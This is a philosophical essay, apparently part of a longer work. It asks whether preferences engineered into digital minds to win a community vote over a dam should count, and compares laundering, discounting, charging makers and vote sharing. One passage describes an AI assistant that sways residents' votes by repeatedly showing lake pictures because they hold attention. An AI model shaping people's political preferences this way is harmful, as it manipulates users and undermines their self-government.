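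The parties would also need to trust each other. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", which are AIs built to enforce an agreement. Two rivals could build one together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the bot, if it is able to, and the more sophisticated party could inspect it. Inspectors would also have to check private computers for undeclared minds. A digital inspector could protect its hosts' privacy by reporting any violations and then erasing its other memories. Bostrom and Shulman think AI is more clearly useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

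A harder problem is that the makers may bargain away something that is not theirs. Each of Goodin's religious groups gives up a wish of its own, and so do makers who agree to stop making minds. But makers who agree to ignore the minds that already exist give up other people's votes, much as if two landowners agreed to strike each other's tenants off the electoral roll without the tenants' consent.

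The minds might accept some bargains. Suppose each side of the dam dispute had made 30 minds. The dam's opponents would win by 90 to 70 if all the minds voted and by 60 to 40 if none did, so neither group of minds would lose anything on this question if both abstained. They would lose a great deal if they also abstained when the community decided whether to keep their computers running, so a bargain they could reasonably accept would cover only the question they were made to influence. In the original case, only the 40 have made minds. Those 30 minds would lose the dam by agreeing to abstain, so they have no more reason to agree than one of Goodin's secure majorities has.

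The agreement therefore works best as a deterrent. If everyone knows beforehand that engineered votes will not count, nobody has a reason to engineer them, and no one has to be silenced. But some maker may test the rule or misunderstand it. The community must then either enforce the rule against minds that have done nothing wrong or show future makers that it won't enforce it.

### What the counting is for

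Goodin's last ground, the logic of counting preferences in the first place, does not depend on a bargain or on any flaw in the preference. Applied to the valley, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A community adds up preferences for a reason, which is to let a decision depend on what those it affects want.
2. Counting a preference serves that reason only if the preference is not itself part of somebody's plan to fix the decision.
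3. The makers gave the 30 minds a preference for the dam as part of a plan to fix the decision.
4. So counting that preference does not serve the reason for adding up preferences.
5. A preference has a claim to count in a decision only if counting it serves that reason.
6. So the minds' preference for the dam has no claim to count in this decision.

This fits the case better than the other grounds do. It explains how the community can ignore the minds' wish for a dam and still count the same wish in 40 residents. It also applies only to the preference that the makers installed to win the vote, so the minds' wishes to go on existing, to be treated decently and to spend their time as they like would keep their full weight.

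Most of the disagreement will be about step 2, and its plausibility depends on what counting the votes is meant to achieve. If the community treats votes as evidence about whether the dam is a good idea, the step is very plausible. Suppose a resident has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a good dam and a 40 per cent chance of supporting a bad one. Each resident's vote for the dam then multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The minds would have voted for the dam whether or not it was good, so their votes leave the odds unchanged.

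The step is also fairly plausible if the purpose is to give everyone an equal share of control, because the 40 makers have arranged 70 votes for the dam, or 1.75 each. But a mind that can listen to arguments and change its vote is not just an extra vote for its maker. The complaint that the makers have more than their share of control therefore weakens as they leave the minds more open to persuasion, although makers who want to be sure of winning will not leave them very open.

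But step 2 seems false if the purpose is to satisfy as many wants as possible. A mind that wants a dam and gets one is equally satisfied no matter who gave it that want. Harsanyi based the obligation to satisfy other people's preferences on sympathy, and sympathy applies to the minds once they exist. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* goes further and argues that people would probably owe more to AIs they had created than to human strangers, much as a parent has special duties to a child. Shulman and Bostrom also separate the creation of new beings from their treatment afterwards. Someone who thinks morality concerns only existing people can object to creating minds with large claims on everybody else, but cannot use that principle to justify ignoring those minds once they exist.

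Suppose a training error had produced another 30 minds exactly like the first 30. Sympathy would give the community the same reason to help both groups. If the community counted the accidental minds and excluded the designed ones, it would treat identical beings differently because of something a third party did.

Sympathy need not settle how votes should be counted, though. A government can care about a hostage and still refuse to pay a ransom, because paying would encourage more kidnappings. Harsanyi applied his sum to general rules, and a rule of counting every manufactured preference would hand decisions to whoever could afford to make the most minds. That would harm existing manufactured minds as well as humans, since later makers could outvote them too. Refusing to count all such preferences also need not reflect prejudice against machines. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether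 people would accept a similar restriction on themselves, and they think societies would limit human reproduction if anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

Unlike the numbered argument, this one accepts that the minds' wish has a claim to count, but overrides it for the sake of a good general rule. It is easier to defend because no one has to deny that the minds would really benefit from getting what they want. The community may also owe them compensation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to misaligned AIs for restricting them to protect public safety, and minds that lose a vote through no fault of their own seem to have at least as good a claim.

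Step 3 is also a problem because it depends on the makers' purpose. Suppose a company builds 30 willing servants who want whatever their 40 owners want, including the dam. Nobody had the vote in mind, so the argument does not apply, but the dam still wins by 70 to 60. If the community counts the servants, makers can easily disguise a manufactured electorate as servants. If it looks only at the effect on the vote, it needs a different argument, which would apply to many more preferences.

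The minds that Shulman and Bostrom would create to protect human rights raise the opposite problem. They fit step 3 perfectly, so the argument would discount them and remove the protection they exist to provide. A defender could exempt plans that everyone affected had accepted beforehand, arguing that counting those minds would carry out a decision the community had made together. The exemption would not cover the 30, because the 60 never accepted that plan. But it makes the argument depend on consent, and the humans and minds who come into existence later will not have consented.

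### When the new minds judge the filter

Somebody also has to decide which preferences a filter excludes. Segal and Zhou would let every member of society correct the others' preferences. If the 30 minds are members, they too would correct other members' preferences.

Suppose 60 of the residents would exclude the minds' wish for a dam, the other 40 and the minds would count it in full, and the community averages these corrections. If only the residents' corrections count, the minds' wish has a weight of 40/100, and the total is 20 − 12 = +8. If the minds' corrections count too, the weight rises to 70/130, and the total falls to about +4. The valley survives in both cases. To win, the makers would need 21 minds with no filter, 36 if the minds' corrections count too, and 51 if only the residents' do.

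The makers could do better still by designing the minds to regard the 60 residents' attachment to the valley as a wrong preference, perhaps because it is sentimental and wasteful, and to exclude it. The valley's 60 votes then shrink to 60 × 100/130, or about 46. The dam has 40 + 30 × 70/130, or about 56, so the total is −10, the same as without the filter.

Under averaging, two groups that exclude each other's preferences always lose the same number of votes, whatever their sizes, so the exclusions cancel out. If one group has 60 members and the other has 30, each member of the larger group loses the approval of 30 judges, and each member of the smaller group loses the approval of 60. Both groups lose 1,800/130, or about 14 votes. Makers can therefore undo a filter by designing minds that disapprove of the people who would impose it.

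Segal and Zhou take the membership of society as given, so their theorem does not settle whether the minds should be among the judges. The community could reserve that role for people who existed before the minds did, so that makers could not enlarge the panel. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar safeguard for individual digital minds, in which an earlier saved copy of a mind approves or vetoes later changes to it. But the people on the community's panel would also have a stake in the result, and the 60 might exclude the minds just to save the valley, whatever they thought of engineered preferences in general.

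The residents would be more impartial if they chose the filter before anyone knew which vote the makers would try to win. But a panel with fixed membership would eventually die out. Children born after the cut-off would have no say in the rule unless the community admitted them. If it did, it would have to explain why it admitted the children and not the minds.

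## Engineered preferences compared with adaptive ones

Most arguments for laundering depend on a preference's content or on how it fits with its holder's other wants, and competent makers can design around both. Accounts of adaptive preferences depend more on where a preference came from, so they look better suited to the valley. To test them fairly, suppose that the 30 minds live well, have plenty of options and know exactly how and why the 40 made them, yet still approve of wanting the dam. If an account still discounts their wish, the objection is to engineering itself and not just to careless or cruel makers.

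### Thirty contented minds

Elster objected to preferences that form behind a person's back, through a process the person does not control. The minds' liking for dams fits that description, but so does the ordinary wish for food, as Colburn points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011). He also complains that Elster never really defines autonomy, and treats it as whatever remains after ruling out desires shaped by a short list of bad mechanisms. That list gives us no way to tell whether making a mind with a desire already in place belongs on it. On Colburn's own account, a preference is suspect when it depends on influences that must stay hidden from the person who holds it. The minds know why they want the dam and want it anyway, so their preference passes this test.

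Some philosophers would settle the matter by whether the minds approve of their own wants, since they think autonomy consists in endorsing one's wants on reflection. Colburn recounts an objection from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she were rid of such disobedient feelings. Her upbringing may have produced that wish, so it is far from clear that her reluctance should give way to it. A person's approval of her wants can therefore itself be suspect. But the woman's reluctance at least gives an observer some reason to look further, and competent makers would leave no such conflict in the 30 minds.

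Nussbaum and Khader ask whether a preference is bad for its holder. The dam would not deprive the minds of anything they need, so their wish for it passes this test too. The wish would fail only if the makers had built minds that a dam would harm, so the test favours makers who treat their voters well.

It is also unclear what living well means for such a mind. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, considers the Aristotelian idea that it means fulfilling one's natural function. A robot has only the functions its designers gave it, so one built to love laundry would flourish by doing laundry. Its designers would have chosen both what it wants and what counts as living well for it. Mill's test may not help either. He thought the higher of two pleasures was the one that most people who knew both would prefer. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, remarks that the answer would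 depend on how many minds of each type somebody made. If 60 people who had tried both preferred rivers to reservoirs and 40 preferred reservoirs, adding 30 reservoir-lovers who had also tried both would make reservoirs the higher pleasure.

Terlazzo's account concerns the options a person had. The minds had good options, since they could walk in the valley, take up chess or vote against the dam. Neither they nor the residents had the option of starting life with different desires, so its absence is no reason to discount only the minds' preferences. A stricter version might also require that the minds can still come to want something else, so it would discount the preferences of some designs but not others.

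Begon's concern with unreliable evidence gives the clearest reason to discount the wish, but only for some purposes. The wish is a good guide to what would please the minds. It also does not reject any of the opportunities that Begon thinks everyone is owed, so her test would not exclude it. But because the minds would vote for any dam, their votes are no evidence about this one.

Even if the makers left the minds some judgement, their votes might add little information. Suppose each mind judges dams as well as a resident did in the earlier example, so that one vote in favour multiplies the odds that the dam is good by 1.5. Thirty independent votes in favour would multiply them by about 190,000. If the minds are copies that always agree, their 30 votes contain no more information than one, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. The makers could avoid this by building minds that judge independently,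 but then each would have a 40 per cent chance of opposing even a good dam. About 12 of the 30 probably would, and the dam would lose by 72 to 58.

### A mind with no earlier self

An adapted person once had other preferences, or could have had them. The fox wanted the grapes before he found he could not reach them. Jayamma may never have wanted equal pay, but she could have grown up somewhere that paid women fairly, and it makes sense to ask what she would have wanted then. Khader's definition similarly depends on whether the person might change her mind after living in better conditions.

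Nobody can ask that about the 30 minds in the same way, because they have wanted the dam for as long as they have existed and their conditions are already good. If the makers had installed a love of river walks instead, on Petersen's view they would have created different people, so no single set of minds could have received either preference.

A correction function can replace an adapted preference with the one its holder would otherwise have had. The engineered minds have no other preference to substitute, so the community can only reduce their weight. An official who changed each mind's score from −1 to +1 would be inventing supporters for the valley, much as the 40 invented them for the dam.

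The missing earlier self also weakens the comparison with brainwashing. Bales discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is not. A dean hypnotises Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Most people would say that Ann is autonomous and that Beth's autonomy is badly impaired, although the two now think alike. Like Beth, the engineered minds had their desire chosen by someone else for his own purposes, but Beth had an earlier way of living for the dean to overwrite, and they had none. This difference is crucial for Petersen, who regards it as plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have opposed, and defends only creating people who have such desires from the start.

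In practice, it may be hard to say when the start was. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain built by a company from scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her initial settings are averages, and at first she has hardly any beliefs or desires. She becomes coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of biological processing. If the 40 gave a mind like Emma a love of dams after that point, there was an earlier Emma, perhaps with her own opinion of the valley, and the community could object on her behalf as it would on Beth's. If they did it near the beginning, there was nobody to consult. Makers who expected the objection would therefore have a reason to install the preference early.

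Copying complicates this further. Suppose the makers altered one mind that loved the valley and then copied it 29 times. The copies would remember loving the valley, although none of them existed when the makers changed the original. It seems reasonable to treat all 30 like Beth, since each remembers a preference it could be asked about.

### Whose good the discount serves

Officials discount a widow's contentment because doing so would make her better off. But when a community disregards the engineered minds' wish for a dam, the 60 residents get more of what they want and the minds get less.

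So neither the charge of paternalism nor the usual defences of it apply. A doctor can check whether a widow is better off, but examining the minds later could not justify taking away their vote, because that was never meant to benefit them. The community has to justify the loss to them, as it would have to justify quarantine to a healthy traveller held for other people's safety. It might do so by showing that manufactured votes threaten everyone, but it cannot rely on the argument used for the widows.

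Some reasons for discounting adaptive preferences also concern other people, so the contrast is imperfect. If officials ignore Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, the other women at the kiln benefit too. Elster's complaint in *Sour grapes* was also partly about justification, since the fox's exclusion from the grapes caused the opinion that was supposed to excuse the exclusion. Similarly, the minds want a dam because of the plan to build one, so their wish can hardly justify the plan.

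This is probably the best argument that the literature on adaptive preferences offers the 60, and it does not depend on any harm to the minds. But without a further limit, it would also count against residents whose parents raised them to love the valley in the hope that they would vote to keep it. The fox's case is also different because his preference hides his own loss, while the 60 know what they would lose and have said so in the vote.

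### Willing servants

Philosophers have written more about minds made to serve than about minds made to vote. Bales considers the kind of designed servants whose creation would be easiest to defend. They are about as sophisticated as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They came into existence wanting to serve, so nobody had to brainwash them, and they have no desires unrelated to their service. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

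One of Bales's reasons is that their desires are derivative. A servant of this kind vacuums because somebody else wants a clean room and cooks because somebody else wants to eat. He compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who chooses her clothes and her guests to suit her husband. The wife still has many desires of her own, but the servant has none. Bales thinks such a life shows a lack of self-respect, and that deliberately creating it shows disrespect for the servant's agency.

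Bales's other reason is that the servants want what they want because it suits their creators, which he thinks impairs their autonomy whatever the desires are for. He does not object to every outside cause, or even to every deliberate one, and he doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him. He suggests that makers can probably preserve a mind's autonomy if they choose its goals with its own flourishing in mind and leave it considerable freedom in how to pursue them.

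The 30 minds fit this argument only partly. Their wish is not derivative, because they want the dam itself, whatever the makers want. The 40 makers did give them this wish to serve the makers' own purposes, as Bales's second reason requires. But the minds have many other interests, and Bales allows that ensuring AIs serve humans to some extent need not impair the AIs' autonomy.

Much then depends on whether the minds could lose the desire. On Mele's account, which Bales finds plausible, makers compel a mind to want something if they leave it practically unable to shed the desire. The makers in the valley have good reason to do that, since the valley would win 66 to 64 if 6 of the 30 minds changed sides. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that AIs with human-level moral standing should be free to explore values other than those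 their makers might impose. Makers who gave the minds this freedom could rely on their votes much less.

Petersen defends the makers of servants. He imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can build a person with almost any hardwired desires, and asks which buttons it would be permissible to press. His reply to the objection about autonomy runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection could one day produce people with an unusually strong love of mathematics, or of helping others.
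2. Those people would be no less autonomous than people are now.
3. The machine could build an exact molecular duplicate of one of them.
4. If the duplicate were less autonomous, autonomy would depend on how somebody came to exist, even when nothing else about the two people differed.
5. That is implausible, so the duplicate is just as autonomous.

He then argues that a strong desire to do laundry is no worse for autonomy than an equally strong desire to do mathematics. A person can reflect on either desire and might reason herself out of it, as Gandhi could reason himself out of acting on hunger.

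Bales would reject step 5 because he thinks autonomy does depend on history, and he appeals to the cases of Ann and Beth. But Beth's case does not settle the matter, since Petersen can say that the dean wronged her by overwriting her earlier desires. Bales and Petersen disagree about whether history still matters when there were no earlier desires to overwrite, and both rely on little more than intuition.

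Petersen also asks whom the maker of a laundry-lover has wronged, since the laundry-lover did not exist before the desire did. Bales replies with an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child would rather live as a slave than never exist. The example convincingly shows that the lack of an earlier victim does not excuse the makers, but slavery harms the child in ways that loving laundry, or dams, need not.

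Petersen is less confident than his argument suggests. He admits sometimes feeling that pressing the buttons is wrong, and warns that people who stand to gain from servants will be tempted to rationalise. His argument also focuses mainly on the life that each button creates. In the valley example, the 20th mind creates a tie and the 21st gets the dam built, although their lives may be equally good. Someone could accept everything he says about laundry and still object to the 21st mind's effect on everyone else.

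### Impaired autonomy and the weight of a vote

Even if Bales is right that the makers impaired the minds' autonomy, it does not follow that the minds' preferences should count for less. Bales explicitly asks whether people should create willing servants, and leaves aside how to treat any that already exist.

His own examples suggest that the fault lies with the maker. Kavka's couple wrong their child, but nobody would conclude that the child's wishes matter less than other people's. If a state halved the vote of Hill's deferential wife because her upbringing had made her servile, it would add to the wrong done to her. Discounting people's preferences because their autonomy was damaged therefore penalises the people who suffered the damage.

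Derivative desires may be an exception. If 30 servants want whatever their owner wants, counting their votes amounts to counting the owner's vote 31 times, and when he changes his mind, all 31 votes change. This repetition is a good reason to discount the servants' votes, and would be even if their autonomy were intact. It does not apply to the valley minds, which may owe their preference to their makers but do not take instructions from them. If all 40 makers turned against the dam, the minds would still vote for it and lose by 100 to 30.

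Petersen's view offers no better basis for a discount. He thinks people should not thwart the rational desires of the persons they create, as far as other people's desires allow. If laundry became unnecessary, he would have people give the laundry-lovers needlessly dirty clothes. By the same reasoning, the community might owe the minds a dam somewhere else, if there is a river nobody minds losing. But the qualification about other people's desires does not settle who should give way in the valley, which the vote was supposed to decide.

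So Bales condemns the makers without giving less weight to what they made, and Petersen would often acquit the makers and still respect the minds' wishes. *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…* argues that even if building servile artificial persons is wrong, the law should permit it, because the wrong is not a sufficient reason to make it a crime. A society that took this view could end up with many lawfully made minds of this kind and would have to decide how to count them.

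### Why a fractional weight fails

Discounting a preference can make sense when it is adaptive. A health ministry might give widows' reports of good health a tenth of the usual weight when it sets its budget, and this wouldn't lead anyone to increase the number of widows. But if engineered preferences are discounted, the makers of minds can offset the discount by making more minds with those preferences.

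With *n* minds at weight *w*, the dam wins whenever *nw* is greater than 20, so a discount raises the makers' costs only by the price of the extra minds. This may not be much. Bradley and Saad expect brain emulations and advanced AI systems to take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, and to be easy to copy. Suppose the first mind costs the makers 500 units and each copy costs 0.1:

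| Weight of each mind | Minds needed to win | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 502 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 504 |
| 0.1 | 201 | 520 |
| 0.01 | 2,001 | 700 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No price is enough |

Cutting the weight of each mind's vote by nine-tenths raises the cost of winning by less than 4 per cent. If the dam is worth 1,000 units to the makers, the scheme stays profitable until the weight falls to 0.004. If copying then becomes ten times cheaper, the weight has to fall to 0.0004. To keep up, a community would have to lower the weight each time copying became cheaper, and would soon be excluding the minds in practice.

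Giving each engineered mind a fixed fraction of a vote is also hardest on the minds that threaten nobody. At a weight of 0.1, five minds made by a hobbyist would have half a vote between them, while a faction that made 5,000 would control 500 votes.

The community needs to limit the product *nw*. Exclusion sets *w* to 0, while a cap on the minds' combined weight lowers *w* as *n* rises. With a cap of 10 votes, the dam's opponents win by 60 to 50 whether the makers build 30 minds or 30 million. But a cap works only if it is smaller than the residents' margin. If the residents had opposed the dam by 52 to 48, the same 10 votes would carry it by 58 to 52, and the community would have needed a cap below 4 or exclusion.

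## Limits meant to spare ordinary human preferences

Excluding the 30 minds, or capping their combined vote tightly enough, would save the valley. But other people also shape much of what humans want, so the community needs to know whether a rule that stops the makers would also take votes from people whose wants came from their parents, a newspaper or a hard life.

### Four human cases

Suppose nobody makes any minds, but eight couples among the 40 belong to a religious community that believes people should put land and water to use. Each couple raises four children in that faith. When the 32 children are old enough to vote, they all want the dam, and it wins 72 to 60.

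The dam's supporters could also win without any new voters. A campaign of false stories about floods might persuade 11 of the 60 to switch, which would be enough. Or the same 11 might change their minds after months of talking to an AI assistant that kept showing them pictures of lakes because the pictures held their attention. Finally, one of the 60 is a woman who has never had electricity at home. She says she doesn't miss it, and votes to keep the valley.

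The assistant is a plausible example. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help form people's preferences as well as respond to them. A weekend of video recommendations, they write, can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They also describe an experiment in which automated agents increased cooperation across a network of people simply by encouraging it between selected pairs. In their view, people always form preferences partly through dealing with other people, tools and institutions, and even a survey can affect the opinion it measures. If so, officials could not recover what the 11 "really" want by subtracting the assistant's influence.

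| Case | Did anyone aim at the preference? | Did this add voters? |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 minds | Yes | Yes |
| Large families | Yes | Yes |
| Propaganda | Yes | No |
| AI assistant | No | No |
| Woman without electricity | No | No |

Parents who set out to make their children want what they themselves want are also designing preferences, so their families are the hardest to distinguish from minds with engineered preferences.

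### Charging the maker

The community could leave every vote unchanged and make whoever created a preference pay for it. This idea draws on a debate about expensive tastes. In *What Is Equality?*, Ronald Dworkin (1981) examined the view that a fair society would distribute resources so that everyone has equal welfare. One of his objections used a hypothetical man, Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. Louis then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied, so equality of welfare would require them to pay for his dinners. Dworkin thought this unacceptable and preferred to equalise people's resources.

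A case in Knight (2009), *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, shows how much compensating someone for such a taste could reduce total welfare. Steve and Harry have £10 each. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a £2 hamburger. Steve used to have the same taste, but he trained himself to prefer steak and now needs a £10 steak to get 10 units. Harry can therefore buy 50 units of welfare and Steve only 10. If they could buy fractions of a meal, equalising their welfare would mean giving Steve £6.67 of Harry's money. Each would then have about 17 units, and their total would fall from 60 to 33.

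The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed that Louis should pay for his own claret, but for a different reason. He thought a fair society should compensate people for disadvantages they are not responsible for, whether in resources or tastes. Louis chose his taste, so he has no claim to compensation. But a man who loves photography and can't help being bored by cheaper hobbies is unlucky, so Cohen would subsidise him.

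Like Louis, the makers in the valley cultivated a taste, but they gave it to other minds. Those minds did not choose to want a dam, so on Cohen's view they should not be worse off for wanting it. Dworkin would help people who have cravings they wish they didn't have, but that help would not extend to these minds, because they approve of wanting the dam.

Schwitzgebel and Garza take a similar view of blame. They discuss a science-fiction scene in which a talking cow comes to a restaurant table and eagerly offers itself as dinner. They think the cow lacks self-respect, but they blame its designers for this.

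Expensive tastes may also be a more realistic problem among makers, who get a dam out of them, than among people like Louis, who end up paying more for the same satisfaction. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that choosing such a taste appears irrational, which raises the question of whether anyone needs to worry about people doing it.

Knight examines two later revisions to Cohen's account. One clarifies that people should bear the cost of a taste only if they are responsible for its expense as well as for having it. If steak cost £2 when Steve took it up, and he could not have foreseen the increase, he should not have to bear the cost. By the same reasoning, a company that gave its household robots a harmless liking for lakes would owe nothing if their town unexpectedly held a vote on a dam years later.

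Cohen also came to think that society should sometimes help people with expensive tastes they chose because they thought them worth having, because asking people to give up such tastes would alienate them from something deep in themselves. Knight replies that almost every chosen taste reflects some judgement of value, even if only that new things are worth trying, so Cohen's view comes close to the equality of welfare he had rejected. The makers may sincerely believe in dams, but Cohen's argument would not excuse them, since they can live by that belief without manufacturing other minds that share it.

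The community could collect the money beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could reproduce very quickly, prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. A similar bond would stop makers from creating minds and then going bankrupt. If each of the 30 minds would lose 1 unit of welfare without the dam, the 40 makers would each have to post 0.75 units.

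The community could make the 40 compensate the residents who lost the valley, but the dam would still win the vote, and a faction that wanted it badly enough would be willing to pay.

Taking votes from the makers would work better. The makers could jointly give up one vote for every mind they create, while each mind gets a full vote. With 30 minds, the makers would have 10 votes left and the valley would win 60 to 40. This follows Cohen's reasoning closely, because only the people who made the choice lose anything. However, the makers have only 40 votes to give up. After that, every further mind adds a vote for the dam, and 61 minds could outvote the 60 residents by themselves.

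Under this charge, both parents in the religious families would lose their votes as soon as their second child was old enough to vote. Few people would accept that as a penalty for having children. Charging the maker works much better against propaganda, because the community can fine the campaigners and let the 11 people they deceived keep their votes. The community could also fine the assistant's developer for carelessness, but could rarely show that the assistant had changed a particular vote.

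The contentment of the woman without electricity would place no obligation on anyone, but Cohen would not treat it as a reason to give her less. He thought a man who can't walk should get a wheelchair even if he is unusually happy without one.

Charging the makers of engineered preferences is an idea from a separate debate about who should bear a cost. It does not depend on preference laundering or adaptive-preference discounting, which both concern how far to count or trust a preference. Its weakness is that the community would have to prove the makers' intent. A government could also abuse the charge by calling its opponents makers and fining a church or a trade union for its members' opinions.

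### Sharing the maker's vote

If makers have to share their votes with the minds they create, the dam's 40 supporters and their 30 minds have 40 votes in total, about 0.57 each, and the valley wins. The total is the same however many of the 40 made the minds. If only ten did, those ten and the 30 minds have a quarter of a vote each, and the other 30 supporters keep their full votes.

This rule is most convincing for copies. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* imagines an AI that can divide and merge at will. On 1 November it becomes a million AIs, which vote for their favourite candidate the next day and merge again on 3 November. Dividing one vote among the million would remove the political advantage, and it would be fairly easy to justify to each of them because they all remember deciding to divide. Shulman and Bostrom also had duplicates in mind when they suggested sharing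 votes. The 30 minds are not duplicates of their makers and made no such decision, but they would still lose almost half a vote each.

Among the religious families, two parents and four children would share two votes, so each would have a third of a vote. An only child and her parents would have two-thirds each. People's political influence would depend on how many siblings they had. If the children inherited their parents' share, each of the four would eventually have half a vote. If they then married people from similar families and also had four children, those children would eventually have a quarter of a vote each, and the next generation an eighth.

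Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning does not require this, because it concerns people who could reproduce as fast as software. The 40 could make their minds in an afternoon, but human families grow slowly. Suppose a religious community starts with 5 per cent of the population and has four children per couple, while everybody else has two. If every child keeps the faith, the community needs five generations, or well over a century, to become a majority. If one child in five leaves, it needs nine generations.

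The community could therefore share votes only when somebody creates voters faster than a set rate. This would spare families while applying the same rule to human and digital voters. A faction that made minds slowly enough would escape the rule, but its opponents would have decades to win those minds over.

The other human cases involve no new voters, so sharing would not affect them. Extending sharing to people who have been persuaded would be a mistake. If the 40 campaigners had to share their votes with the 11 residents they deceived, the valley would win by 49 to 40, but each of the 11 would lose about a fifth of a vote for having believed a lie. Officials could then easily treat people who had changed their minds after hearing a good argument the same way.

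A greater danger is that sharing makes votes easy to buy. Suppose the 40 pay one of the valley's supporters to register as the creator of 99 minds that want the dam. She would then share her vote with them, and 99 of its 100 parts would go to the dam. Eleven such deals would be enough for the dam to win by about 51 to 49. A secret ballot ordinarily keeps buyers from being sure they will get the votes they pay for, but these buyers can be sure because they designed the voters to want the dam.

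To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to whoever paid for the minds, not whoever signed for them. It would also have to deal with theft. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could copy a digital mind without its consent. If copies automatically shared the original's vote, a thief could take most of a digital resident's vote by making altered copies of her.

A cap on the minds' combined vote is a looser version of sharing, because it lets them add a few votes to the total. A cap for each maker would be much weaker. If every maker could add one vote, the 40 could create one mind each and win 80 to 60.

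Even a single cap for everyone, say 5 votes, could set off a race, since the valley's supporters might make 270 minds of their own, leaving the dam's 30 minds with only a tenth of the 5 votes. But neither side could gain more than 5 votes, however many minds it made.

Sharing has some basis in Goodin's argument for laundering from the logic of counting. If the purpose of counting is to give everyone equal control, nobody should be able to multiply their own influence. But sharing does not depend on what the minds want. It would reduce their votes in the same way if they opposed the dam, so officials would not have to judge anyone's preference.

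### Counting welfare without giving a vote

The minds would lose less if the community counted their welfare in full but gave them no say over its goals or those of an AI that served it. The valley would win by 60 to 40, but nobody could give the minds miserable work or switch them off to save electricity. Bostrom and Shulman hold that society must consider the welfare of any AI with moral status, and that beings with equal status need not have equal political power, though they do not propose exactly this arrangement.

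Ng and Begon also separate people's welfare from what they say they want. But Begon had a reason to distrust the widows' contentment as a guide to what they were owed, whereas nobody doubts that the 30 minds want the dam or that it would please them. The reason to deny them a vote is to protect everyone else's share of control, and those accounts of welfare do not provide that reason.

Counting welfare in full could also bring back the original problem. Suppose a town divides an income of 1,000 units equally among 100 residents, who each need at least 5 units to live. If somebody creates 900 minds with an equal claim, everyone gets 1 unit. That may be plenty for the new minds, but the residents would starve. Shulman and Bostrom expect a universal basic income to face this difficulty.

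Dividing the money according to need might not help the residents. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. Anyone trying to support as much life as possible would therefore give the energy to the digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for a future in which digital minds have created enormous wealth. Humans might get 0.01 per cent of all resources, and digital minds that are especially good at turning resources into welfare might get the rest. For someone who cares only about total welfare, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving those minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because even their small share would be vast. This could work for resources that can be divided, such as money or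 energy, but the residents must either build the dam or not build it.

Minds without votes would also depend on somebody else to protect them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that at least the largest AI organisations give someone the job of representing digital minds' interests. That person would be in a difficult position if the minds' makers paid their salary. The minds might not complain if their makers had designed them to accept bad treatment. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Votes would at least give such minds some power if they later changed their view.

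For humans, losing the vote would be a severe penalty. The 32 children of the religious families would grow up well cared for but with no political rights. The residents deceived by propaganda could not vote against the people who had lied to them, and those influenced by the assistant could not vote to regulate it.

Officials could also use this limit against the woman without electricity. They might conclude that a dam would improve her life, count that improvement in the dam's favour and ignore her vote for the valley. If 21 of the 60 were like her, ignoring their votes would let the dam win by 40 to 39. The dam's supporters would then have a reason to look for contented poor people among their opponents.

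A temporary exclusion is easier to defend. Children also have to wait for the vote, and the minds could get it after several years of living independently and hearing other views. But the community would have to decide how to measure those years. Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Even at a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through 18 years in less than a week. That might be long enough for the mind to reconsider its wish for a dam, but the residents would have hardly any time to talk to it.

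### Exempting humans

The simplest way to protect ordinary people is to apply the filter only to nonhuman minds. Officials would then have no reason to investigate anyone's parents, newspapers or AI assistant. All human votes would count in full, and the 30 minds would have no vote.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* presents an argument against drawing a moral line at humanity:

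1. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them that explains why.
2. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. So those AIs deserve as much moral consideration as human beings.

On this view, only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. One supporting example is an imaginary society in which some people have artificial brains, but neither they nor their friends know it. If somebody found out, it would be cruel to treat the people with artificial brains as lesser beings.

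Another argument starts with a surgeon replacing one small part of a person's brain with an artificial part that does exactly the same job. The patient should keep all her rights, and if so, she should still have them after the surgeon has replaced her whole brain in the same way. If one of the 60 had these operations, anyone defending an exemption for humans would have to say when she lost her vote, or accept that being made of artificial parts is not what matters.

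Equal consideration can be compatible with unequal political power, so the argument does not show that every AI should have a full vote. A defender of the filter could say the relevant difference is that AI minds can be copied quickly, or that their makers created them to win a vote. But then the rule should refer to that difference and not to being human. An AI that grew up slowly among the residents might not differ from them in either way.

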